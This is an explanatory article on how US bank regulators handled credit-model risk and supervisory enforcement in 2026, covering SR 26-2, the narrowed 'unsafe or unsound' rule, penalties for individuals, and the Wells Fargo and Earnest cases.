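The regulators expected internal auditors to verify that validations took place on time, that the bank's list of models was complete and that validators had enough skill and standing to report bad news. Any auditor who had helped to validate a model should stay out of the audit of the overall framework, to avoid assessing their own work. Auditors did not have to repeat the validation, so they would not normally be at fault for missing a flaw in a model, but they could be at fault for failing to notice that nobody had validated it.

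A bank's list of its models, called the inventory, is one of the first places to look for a responsible person. The regulators suggested that it record each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the names of the people responsible for developing and validating it, and the dates of past and planned checks. They also wanted business managers to document why they had chosen a particular model. With such records, the bank in the example could have found out within a day whether anyone had approved the model for self-employed borrowers.

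The regulators held the board of directors ultimately responsible for the framework, though they expected it to delegate the work. Senior managers had to assign competent staff, ensure effective challenge, fix problems promptly and report to the board regularly. Directors had to ensure that model risk stayed at a level they were willing to accept. They had to know how much of the bank's lending depended on gradient-boosted trees and what the validators thought, though they did not need to understand the technique.

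Banks could also allow for error by making a model's output more cautious. The regulators accepted this but warned banks not to use it as an excuse to avoid improving a poor model, and they wanted banks to define and measure the added caution. In the example, adding one percentage point to every probability of default would have covered the $1.2 million that came from the economy, if the bank had also raised its interest rates to match.

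A bank that bought a model kept these duties. Under SR 11-7, banks were to obtain evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, test results and a clear account of the model's limits. Banks then had to validate their own use of it. If a vendor would not reveal its code, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the scores responded, compare the scores with another model's and track results on its own customers. It also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model. Banks that hired outside validators needed someone on staff who could understand and evaluate the validators' work.

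In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that it was not enough for developers and users to accept a model, because the bank as a whole ultimately bears the model risk. They gave this as a reason for independent validation, and it has no bearing on whether a court would hold an individual liable. But it shows that supervisors hold the bank responsible for all of a loss, whichever employee or vendor made the mistake. How the bank divides that responsibility internally is a separate matter.

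### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps the main ideas and drops much of the detail.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any method that uses theory or assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic is out, and so are fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
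| Model risk | Adverse consequences of any kind | Adverse financial consequences |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Possible if data are scarce, with safeguards | Possible for reasons such as an urgent business need, with safeguards |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
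| Overrides | Document, evaluate and track | No mention |
| Model owner | Accountable for use and performance | No mention; banks decide who is responsible for each activity |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No mention |
| Vendor models | Bank obtains evidence from the vendor, validates its own use and plans for losing the model | Bank seeks to understand, validate and monitor the model; no mention of a back-up plan |

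The $30 billion threshold indicates which banks the guidance is most relevant to, but it does not exempt smaller ones. The agencies wrote that the guidance may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change to national banks, the OCC described the guidance as applicable to community banks, subject to those limits. Even so, a bank with $2 billion in assets could put a tenth of its money into the loans in the example and be well outside the guidance's main audience. In *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the San Francisco Fed had told banks that the earlier guidance applied, as appropriate, to every organisation the Federal Reserve supervised.

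Under the narrower definition of a model, a scorecard built with logistic regression probably still counts, because it rests on statistical theory. A US bank whose system sorts applicants by hand-written if-then rules, as most of the German systems in HIIG's study did, could now treat that system as outside the guidance, even though such rules can refuse good applicants just as a statistical model can.

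The 2011 and 2026 texts are closer on independence than they look. In 2011 the regulators already wrote that independence should be judged by actions and outcomes, and in 2026 they still wanted critics with expertise, objectivity and enough standing to bring about change. They dropped the general presumption that validators should have no part in building or using the model, and the advice on paying validators for the quality of their reviews. They still give misaligned incentives between developers and validators as an example of a conflict of interest that a bank should address.

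The expectation of a yearly review had already weakened before April. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually. Now each bank sets the timing by the model's purpose, how often it changes and the available data. The agencies want banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on how much business it affects and how important its purpose is. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list it and watch for changes. This is sensible for a minor budgeting tool. For a credit model, however, a missed yearly review was easy to prove, whereas a bank can defend a longer interval as a matter of judgement.

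The word "override" does not appear in SR 26-2. The agencies mention overlays, which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output, such as raising every probability of default by one percentage point before a recession. Unlike an override, an overlay applies to many loans at once. A bank may well go on tracking overrides, but its examiners can no longer quote a passage of the model-risk guidance where the agencies ask for it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

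The agencies have also dropped the warning about users who welcome flattering results. They now describe criticism from business managers as a way to improve models, and note that managers may ask questions when results are unexpected. This is a loss for lending, because a dangerous credit model can produce results that everyone expects and likes until borrowers start to default.

SR 26-2 still covers the biggest mistake in the example. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and that sound practice involves considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. This wording is softer than the 2011 guidance, but a bank would fall short of both if, without any extra analysis, it made 2,000 loans to a group its model had barely covered.

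The agencies' promise not to criticise a bank for that alone rests on regulations already in force. Under the OCC's version, examiners cannot issue a matter requiring attention, and the agency cannot bring an enforcement action, for "non-compliance" with guidance, but examiners can cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. An examiner who objects to the self-employed loans must therefore show that the bank broke a law or acted imprudently, and can use SR 26-2 only to illustrate what a prudent bank would have done. This may have become harder in August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

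### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of SR 26-2 because they considered both new and quickly changing. Ordinary machine-learning credit models remain covered. For anything SR 26-2 doesn't cover, the agencies told banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls.

SR 26-2 can apply to only part of the system that processes a loan application. Suppose an AI agent reads an applicant's tax returns and passes an income figure to a gradient-boosted credit model. SR 26-2 covers the credit model but not the agent. If the agent misreads the income, the credit model will produce a wrong score even though it works as intended. The agencies want banks to consider input quality for the credit model, so its validator would still have reason to check the figures. The guidance doesn't cover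 who should test the agent itself.

Examiners have begun asking about such systems anyway. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination, according to Quartz (2026), which cited a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. They ask how banks govern AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, what technical limits they place on it, how people review its output and whether the bank can shut it down in an emergency. As of June, the agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not demanded specific practices. But if a bank tells an examiner in writing who reviews its AI decisions, that record may matter later.

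State regulators went further in September, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released a framework for examining AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The framework gives their examiners questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk. It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Most US banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the state framework applies to many lenders that the federal guidance largely does not cover.

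The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law has until now called artificial intelligence, together with their future promise. The framework covers lending decisions among many other uses, but the agency considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 covers other systems.

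Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By the same reasoning, an agent that can approve a $20,000 loan deserves more scrutiny than a far more capable one that summarises the file for a loan officer.

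The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank may weigh when it assesses a use, including the effect on customers, whether the bank can reverse a decision, how independently the system acts and how well the bank can explain the result. A wrongly approved loan is hard to reverse once the borrower has the money, while a wrongful refusal is easier to correct, but only if somebody discovers it.

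The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it, like the risk analyst who decides the yellow cases. A human on the loop watches the system at work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A manager who monitors thousands of automatic approvals through a weekly report, and cannot halt them without a committee meeting, would probably not count as on the loop. This affects blame because a person in the loop has decided a particular borrower's case, while a person on the loop can be at fault only for failing to notice a pattern or to act on it.

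The framework suggests that the board and senior managers may name accountable executives and an owner for each use. These roles resemble the model owner, a role dropped in SR 26-2. It is a little odd that an OCC document now suggests an owner for a bank's AI writing assistant when the current guidance on conventional credit models mentions none.

None of this binds the banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI or how they manage its risks, and it does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But Morrison Foerster advises that the framework shows what examiners may consider, and a prudent bank will probably read it that way.

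In April the agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments from banks and the public but sets no standards. Five months later, when the state framework appeared, PYMNTS still described generative AI as outside the federal guidance on model risk.

### Is the lighter approach better?

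The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The argument for this is good. Validators have limited time, and reviewing every minor model each year leaves less for the credit model that could lose millions. Detailed guidance can also encourage banks to produce paperwork for examiners instead of looking for problems. Guidance with fewer instructions should stay relevant longer, which is useful when technology changes faster than regulators can rewrite their guidance.

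Examiners may not need new rules either. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Consumer credit laws and the power to act against imprudent conduct apply whatever technology a bank uses.

Critics worry most about responsibility. A commentary in American Banker, a trade newspaper, asks whether a bank could tell its regulator, without making a phone call first, which person (not which committee or department) is accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Another American Banker commentary argues that AI is moving faster than existing validation methods were designed to handle, and that banks should work out who is accountable without waiting for regulators to tell them.

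The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The appeal was about threats that AI makes worse, particularly cyberattacks, rather than bad loans, but the same limits apply to an examiner who finds a poorly controlled credit model.

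Flexibility is much easier to justify for the timing of reviews than for accountability. Letting a bank skip the yearly review of a trivial model saves work and risks little. Dropping the expectation that lenders have a model owner and track overrides saves almost nothing, since large banks already do both, and it removes a reason for smaller or newer lenders to start. Records of the owner and the overrides would also show who was responsible for the $1.8 million lost on self-employed borrowers and the $0.6 million lost on overrides.

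Nobody can yet tell whether the change has affected losses. Credit scores predict risk over the next 24 months, so the first full results on loans made under SR 26-2 will not be available before the spring of 2028.

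## When can US regulators punish a bank, and when its staff?

Guidance such as SR 26-2 is not enforceable, so US regulators' power to punish comes mainly from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Congress extended section 8 in 1966 so that regulators could order banks to stop dangerous conduct. It covers both banks and individuals, but applies different tests to each.

The difference widened on 27 August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule that narrowed their grounds for acting against a bank. The rule took effect on 2 November. The agencies kept the older test for individuals, so a loss too small to count against a large bank may still count against the employee who caused it.

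### From an examiner's remark to an order

Suppose an examiner finds that the bank in the example is lending to self-employed people with a model that nobody tested on them. The mildest response is a supervisory observation, an informal comment on a weakness that doesn't meet the standard for an MRA. The bank's managers don't have to act on it or tell the board. Under the agencies' new rule (Federal Register, 2026), examiners may not demand an action plan or turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it. They may still consider the weakness when they rate the bank.

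An MRA goes to the board of directors, and the bank has to correct the problem. MRAs are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn of them. Failing to correct one is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. A regulator that wants to go further must therefore prove the case under section 8.

US regulators' main tool is the cease-and-desist order. A regulator may issue one if a bank, or a person connected with it, has engaged or is about to engage in an unsafe or unsound practice, or has broken a law, a regulation or a written agreement with the regulator. For example, the order could forbid the bank to lend to self-employed people until a validator has tested the credit model on them. If the bank or the person profited unjustly, or showed reckless disregard for the law, the regulator can also order them to compensate for the loss.

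A bank that disputes the charges gets a hearing before an administrative law judge. The agency's leadership then decides the case, and the bank can appeal to a federal court. Banks usually agree to an order without a hearing. This is called a consent order, and it has the same legal force. Regulators normally publish these orders, so the public often first learns of a problem from a consent order, years after examiners raised it.

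Regulators don't have to take the steps in sequence. If the conduct is likely to make the bank insolvent or drain its assets before a hearing ends, they can issue a temporary order at once. The FDIC can also terminate a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

### Fines and bans

Civil money penalties come in three tiers. Each applies per day, to banks and individuals alike.

| Tier | Conduct | What else the regulator must show | Maximum per day in the statute |
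|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violation of a law, a regulation, a final order or a written agreement | Nothing | $5,000 |
| 2 | Any Tier 1 violation, a reckless unsafe or unsound practice, or a breach of fiduciary duty | A pattern of misconduct, more than a minimal loss to the bank (actual or likely), or a gain for the offender | $25,000 |
| 3 | A knowing violation, unsafe or unsound practice, or breach of fiduciary duty | The offender knowingly or recklessly caused a substantial loss or made a substantial gain | $1 million for a person; for a bank, $1 million or 1% of its assets, whichever is less |

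Regulators raise these limits for inflation, and by 2025 they were about two and a half times the amounts in the table. When setting a fine, regulators must consider the offender's financial resources and good faith, the seriousness of the conduct and any earlier offences.

Regulators can fine a bank or its staff for an unsafe or unsound practice only if the offender was at least reckless. They could not fine a validator on that ground for carelessly overlooking a shortage of self-employed borrowers in the training data. But they can impose a Tier 1 fine for a violation of law even if nobody meant to break the law and the bank lost nothing.

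A ban from banking applies only to individuals. The regulator has to establish three things, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls misconduct, effect and culpability:

- The person violated a law or an order, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty (the duty of care and loyalty to the bank).
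- As a result, the bank has suffered or will probably suffer financial loss or other damage, depositors' interests have suffered or could suffer, or the person gained something.
- The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The ban covers every insured bank in the country and lasts until regulators agree to lift it. The third requirement protects people who made an honest mistake, such as a loan officer who approved several borrowers below the cut-off and misjudged them. That officer lost the bank money but did not show wilful or continuing disregard for its safety. Regulators can start proceedings up to six years after a person leaves the bank, so resigning does not protect anyone.

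### Who counts as an institution-affiliated party?

Regulators can use section 8 against an individual only if that person is an "institution-affiliated party". Directors, officers, employees and agents of the bank qualify automatically, as do controlling shareholders other than bank holding companies. Consultants and other shareholders qualify if they take part in conducting the bank's affairs.

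Independent contractors, including lawyers, appraisers and accountants, qualify only if they knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation of law, a breach of fiduciary duty or an unsafe or unsound practice. That conduct must also have caused, or be likely to cause, more than a minimal financial loss to the bank or a significant adverse effect on it.

US regulators can treat a bank's employee and a contractor differently for the same mistake. If the bank's own developer carelessly leaves the self-employed out of the training data, a regulator can at least consider a cease-and-desist order against that developer. A contractor who makes the same mistake is not an institution-affiliated party, but one who knew that the model had failed its tests on the self-employed and hid the results could become one.

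### What is an unsafe or unsound practice at a bank?

Congress never defined the phrase. For decades, courts have borrowed a description that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. Horne described conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, which could expose a bank, its shareholders or the insurance funds to "abnormal risk or loss or damage" if it continued. In the new rule, the OCC and FDIC keep Horne's first part and tighten the second. A practice, act or failure to act at a bank is now unsafe or unsound only if it meets both of these conditions:

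1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails.

Some commenters wanted to drop the first condition. The agencies refused, because a bank could then be liable for any risk that went badly, even if it had acted sensibly. In the example, the $1.2 million that the bank lost to the weak economy is not evidence of an unsafe practice. The agencies also declined to publish a list of prudent standards, but they said that a bank need not match the best practices examiners see at its competitors.

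The agencies chose "likely" to exclude harm that is speculative or merely possible. They had asked whether to set a minimum probability, such as 10% or 51%. Some commenters wanted "more likely than not", while others preferred "reasonably foreseeable", arguing that a risk can be excessive even when it will probably turn out well. The agencies set no number, saying that nobody can calculate such probabilities precisely. They also set no time limit, which leaves much room for dispute over credit models because their losses appear slowly.

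"Material" has no numerical threshold. Harm means financial losses or other negative effects on a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to reputation counts only through its financial effects, and a small loss does not count even if it is certain. The agencies gave poor underwriting as an example of conduct that may qualify. A single act can be enough if the harm is large.

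The threshold for material harm also depends on the bank. It falls as the risks from a bank's size, complexity, activities and capital structure increase, and examiners may then look at the harm to one business line or product. At a small, simple bank they look at the whole institution. OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, describes this as tailoring. The agencies add that even at the largest banks, harm to a narrow product that is immaterial to the bank overall would not be enough.

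### When can examiners demand a correction?

Examiners may issue an MRA on weaker evidence of future harm. The practice must still be imprudent and the harm material, but the harm need only be one that "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A foreseeable condition need not be the most likely one.

The agencies illustrated this with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. In their view, examiners could have treated a sharp rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022 and issued an MRA over the bank's vulnerability to it. By the same logic, an examiner today could ask how much a bank would lose on its personal loans if unemployment rose, without predicting a recession.

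Regulators can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law, even if the violation doesn't harm the bank's finances. This is the more promising route for applicants whom a model wrongly refuses, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, counts as a banking law. The agencies plan to issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations. These include violations that are repeated or widespread, have more than a minimal effect on the bank or its customers, call for more than minimal restitution, or involve insider misconduct. Rejected applicants count as customers here, and the effect on them need not be financial. If a bank's software gives thousands of people the wrong reasons for a refusal, that pattern alone could justify an MRA, even if the bank's loans are profitable.

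However, the OCC and FDIC do not issue MRAs for violations of consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has that responsibility, so an applicant whom a large bank wrongly refused must depend on the CFPB instead.

Mistakenly refused applicants may also become harder to find. One of the few ways to discover them is a lookback, in which a bank reviews its old files for errors, but Crowell & Moring reports that the OCC's new manual makes lookbacks the exception. To require one, examiners need a senior official's approval and objective facts, such as evidence of substantial consumer harm or a systemic pattern.

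### Why did the agencies leave individuals out?

In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC had proposed a single definition for banks and individuals. A few commenters objected that one person's conduct could rarely do material harm to a large bank, even if it caused a sizeable loss. Under the proposal, regulators' power to punish an employee would have depended more on the size of the employer than on how bad the conduct was.

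The agencies agreed. They worried that someone who underwrote loans badly at a large bank would escape "any remedy or recourse", then move to a smaller bank and do the same there. They therefore limited the final definition to banks. Cases against individuals still follow the earlier standards and appeals court decisions.

For officers and directors, the law firm Crowell & Moring explains, regulators must still show that they acted imprudently in a way that created an abnormal risk of loss to the bank. Material harm does not have to be likely. *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that in some cases and courts this will be easier for regulators to prove than the new test for banks.

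Judges have disagreed over whether a practice must threaten a bank's financial integrity to count as unsafe. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used language suggesting that it must in *Johnson v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1996), and section 8 lets a person appeal an agency's final order to that court wherever the bank is based. The OCC and FDIC do not read such rulings as necessarily requiring doubt about a bank's survival, but an employee of a very large bank has an obvious reason to argue that they do. An appeal may therefore reopen the gap that the agencies tried to close.

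Regulators can avoid this dispute by relying on other grounds. They can act against a person for violating a law or regulation, whatever the size of the bank, and a breach of fiduciary duty can support a fine or a ban. Neither ground changed in August. The agencies also rejected a request to protect directors who approve a loan or a policy unless the approval breached their fiduciary duties under state law. In their view, a director can engage in an unsafe practice without breaching a fiduciary duty.

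### What did the Federal Reserve do?

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. It did not take part in the rule, but it had already raised its own thresholds in April through *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo to staff by two heads of its supervision division. Staff could issue an MRA over safety and soundness only if a deficiency had caused significant financial harm or would, if not fixed in time, create "a significant probability of significant harm". For an enforcement action against a bank, they had to find an abnormal probability of abnormal harm, or abnormal harm that had already happened. The memo defines abnormal as "substantially higher than normal or significant".

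Guynn and Williams gave two examples of losses that would clearly count as significant. One would leave the bank below the "well capitalized" level in the capital rules, and the other would quickly drain a significant amount of cash. They also gave banks an incentive to look for their own mistakes. If a bank finds a deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it in a reasonable way, the Federal Reserve will normally treat it as an observation instead of an MRA. A bank whose validator reports the problem with self-employed borrowers in July, and whose managers then cap the lending, would be in a much better position than one that waits for an examiner.

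The memo sets an enforcement test for banking organisations but not for individuals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, in February 2026 it began reviewing all outstanding MRAs about safety and soundness, to close or downgrade any that did not meet its new standard. It issued another version of its operating principles on 24 September (*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026). Because the principles are staff instructions, the Federal Reserve can change them much more easily than the OCC and FDIC can change their rule.

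### The same loans at two banks

The $200 million of personal loans in the example lost $3.6 million more than the bank had forecast. Suppose two banks each made those loans, with the same model and the same mistakes. One bank has $2 billion in assets and the other has $500 billion. Assume each earns 1% of its assets a year before tax and has capital equal to 10% of its assets.

| | $2 billion bank | $500 billion bank |
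|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Capital | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Excess loss as a share of annual profit | 18% | 0.07% |
| Excess loss as a share of capital | 1.8% | 0.007% |
| Unsafe or unsound practice by the bank | Arguable | Very unlikely |
| MRA for financial harm | Plausible | Unlikely |
| MRA from the OCC or FDIC for breaking consumer-credit law | Possible | No; the CFPB is responsible |
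| Action against an employee | Possible | Possible |

At the smaller bank, imprudence is easier to establish than material harm. Managers opened a new line of lending without testing the model on the new borrowers, and kept lending after the stability index had passed the danger threshold. The bank lost almost a fifth of a year's profit, but a third of the excess losses came from the economy, and its capital has barely fallen. Under the Federal Reserve's test, the bank would have to lose tens of millions of dollars to drop below "well capitalized". Tailoring also makes a finding less likely, because a small, simple bank has a higher threshold for harm.

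The words "if continued" could change the answer if the bank's managers planned to lend the self-employed $400 million on the same terms. The bank lent them $40 million and lost $1.8 million more than the model and the economy would explain. On $400 million, the excess would be about $18 million, or nearly a whole year's profit. An examiner who saw that plan would have a good case for an MRA, and probably for an order if the bank went ahead.

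At the larger bank, the loans are 0.04% of assets. The lower threshold for big banks hardly helps regulators act, because the agencies ruled out action over a narrow product that is immaterial to the bank as a whole. If the bank had made the same mistake across $20 billion of personal loans, the excess loss would be $360 million, about 7% of annual profit. Examiners could then assess the harm to the personal-lending business and might well find it material.

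The larger bank's head of personal lending is in a quite different position. Suppose this manager saw the warning at the end of June and kept lending until December, at a cost of about $0.9 million. Once the regulator has shown a reckless unsafe practice, Tier 2 requires only a more than minimal loss. This loss is trivial for the bank but surely meets that test. At $25,000 a day, the statutory maximum for those 184 days is $4.6 million, though an actual fine would probably be far smaller. Six months of ignoring the warning might also count as continuing disregard for the bank's safety, which would support a ban.

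The case against the manager might still fail. The manager could argue that $0.9 million was not an abnormal risk for a bank with $50 billion in capital, or that other staff had said the index was unreliable. But a regulator could at least bring the case, while a case against the bank over the same loans would probably fail at the start. So when a large bank has a small loss, the rule leaves employees more exposed relative to the bank, although the legal test for employees has not changed.

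### Does the rule go too far?

The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. Supporters argued that too many examination findings concerned paperwork and other non-financial matters, and that bank staff spent more and more time responding to them. They also expected a published standard to make examiners more consistent and appeals easier for banks. The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, describes the aims as restoring clarity and discipline to supervision and encouraging more proportionate enforcement.

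The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and estimates that its banks will save more than $100 million a year. It cites consultants' fees of $300 to $1,200 an hour at the leading firms. At those rates, 1,000 hours of consulting on an MRA about the self-employed loans would cost $300,000 to $1.2 million, which is a lot compared with a loss of $1.8 million.

Opponents fear that examiners will have to wait too long to act. In February 2026, five Democratic senators led by Elizabeth Warren asked the agencies to withdraw the proposal, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter singled out the supervision of large banks because of their size. American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal* reported the senators' argument that regulators would have to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks. Other commenters warned that banks might raise their profits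 by neglecting controls, and that weak procedures are often an early sign of later losses.

The agencies answered that the MRA standard still lets examiners act early, and that the link between procedures and later losses did not match their supervisory experience. They cited no figures for this. They acknowledged that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but they considered this unlikely.

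For credit models, the opponents have the better argument on timing. At the end of June in the example, the bank had a clear warning but few defaults. An examiner at the $2 billion bank would have struggled to show that the $40 million line alone could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, and would probably have made an observation. The bank could have ignored it and made the other 1,000 loans. Supporters can reasonably reply that $0.9 million is a commercial risk for managers to judge, and that examiners should save their effort for losses that could sink a bank. This reply is weaker when hundreds of banks rely on similar models, because their combined losses may be material even if each bank's loss is not. The agencies acknowledged that risks to the financial system were not the focus of these powers.

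Warren pressed again in the autumn with the appeal over AI risks that Law360 reported, but the rule still took effect. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, writes that the rule gives banks more responsibility for managing their own downside risk.

State supervisors have not changed their approach, and a state examiner may write a formal finding where a federal one would only make an observation. Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks to keep tracking observations and to record why they chose to fix or accept a weakness. In the example, such a record would help the bank defend its decision to keep lending after June, but would also show which manager made that decision.

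## What happened to lenders whose automated decisions failed?

In three well-documented failures similar to that of the bank in the example, no regulator punished a lender for money it lost through a machine-learning credit model. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, wrongly refused help to mortgage borrowers because of a calculation error in a software tool. Massachusetts took action against Earnest, a student lender, over AI models and staff decisions that allegedly harmed applicants. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on a single client after its staff set aside their own risk measures, and no machine learning was involved.

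Machine-learning models may still have caused losses. A bank may have received a confidential Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) over its credit model. To go further, a regulator would have to separate the losses caused by the model from those caused by the economy, which is much harder than proving a calculation error or an ignored limit.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool

Lenders can modify a mortgage's terms so that a borrower who has fallen behind can afford to keep the home. Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to help decide who qualified for these loan modifications. Between March 2010 and April 2018, the tool overstated the attorneys' fees of some homeowners in foreclosure, according to a company filing reported by Fortune (2018). The inflated fees presumably made modifications look more expensive than they were. The bank refused or never offered a modification or repayment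 plan to 870 customers who should have qualified, and about 545 of them lost their homes.

Wells Fargo uncovered the problem in stages. It corrected a first error in October 2015, as the North Carolina radio station WFAE (2018) reported, but did not disclose it publicly until August 2018, when it counted 625 wrong refusals and 400 foreclosures. A wider internal review then found a related error, and the bank raised both figures in November. The new controls came in April 2018, two and a half years after the first correction.

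The 870 cases work out at about nine a month, too few to show up in the overall results of a large mortgage lender. The default and stability tests that a bank runs on its credit model would not have found them. Calculating the fees by hand for a sample of borrowers and comparing them with the tool's is a much simpler check, and it would have found the error. Once the bank knew about the error, it could also rerun an old file with the right fee, so these borrowers could prove their case more easily than most wrongly refused applicants can.

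The bank apologised, and in August 2018 it had set aside $8 million for the people affected, according to UPI (2018). That averages about $9,200 for each of the 870 customers, which is very little for someone who lost a home. Some borrowers later filed a class action, which the bank settled.

In September 2021 the OCC fined Wells Fargo $250 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) covers the bank's whole programme for borrowers in difficulty and does not mention the attorneys' fees or the 870 customers. The OCC found that faulty decision tools and operational weaknesses in the programme had harmed customers. Weak controls had kept the bank from detecting and counting wrong decisions in time, and from compensating people fully and promptly. Internal auditors had not covered every aspect of the problems the bank already knew about.

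The OCC also fined Wells Fargo for violating a 2018 order that required it to improve compliance and compensate customers (OCC, 2021). The OCC therefore penalised the bank mainly for weak controls and being slow to fix problems. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

A separate cease-and-desist order, also titled *Consent Order* (2021), required the bank's staff to analyse what could go wrong before changing a decision tool, and to test afterwards that the change worked as intended. Managers needed figures on how often the tools produced correct decisions. Independent risk staff had to oversee the tools as well as the models, which closed a gap, because a bank can check its statistical models carefully and neglect a simple calculator. The bank also had to consider pausing foreclosures on affected borrowers until it had compensated them, and could not buy mortgage servicing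 in bulk while the order lasted.

The OCC did not name any employee as responsible in either order, but it kept the right to pursue individuals later, as it did in the separate cases over the bank's sales practices. In December 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over failures in car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. Those failures included wrongly refused mortgage modifications, but most of the money was for problems unrelated to the tool.

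The OCC would find it harder to bring the 2021 case today. Under the rule that took effect in November 2026, it would have to show actual or likely material harm to the bank's finances, and 870 wrong refusals would hardly affect Wells Fargo's. A tool that only adds up fees and applies fixed rules might also fall outside SR 26-2's definition of a model. The OCC could still fine the bank for violating the 2018 order, but customers wronged by a bank's first offence would depend largely on the CFPB, a state or their own lawyers.

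### Earnest's models and its underwriters

In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement filed in court instead of a lawsuit, sets out the allegations. Earnest denies them and says it broke no law.

Earnest's models scored each applicant, and the score produced an interest rate and a recommendation to approve or refuse. Fixed "knockout rules" eliminated some applicants earlier. Until June 2023, Earnest used one such rule to automatically refuse anyone without at least a green card (US permanent residence), before considering whether they could repay.

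Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendation on both approval and price, although officially a senior credit officer or committee had to approve any exception. Earnest had no written policy on when to make exceptions and no established way of recording them. An underwriter could offer a better rate to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, regardless of the score. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results, and staff worried in internal chats that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Without records, Earnest could not have checked whether the overrides improved on the model.

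The state also objected to the refinancing model's use of the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. The model used this rate until September 2017, so two graduates with the same income and repayment record could receive different scores if they had attended different colleges. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that never mentions race disadvantages one racial group more than another.

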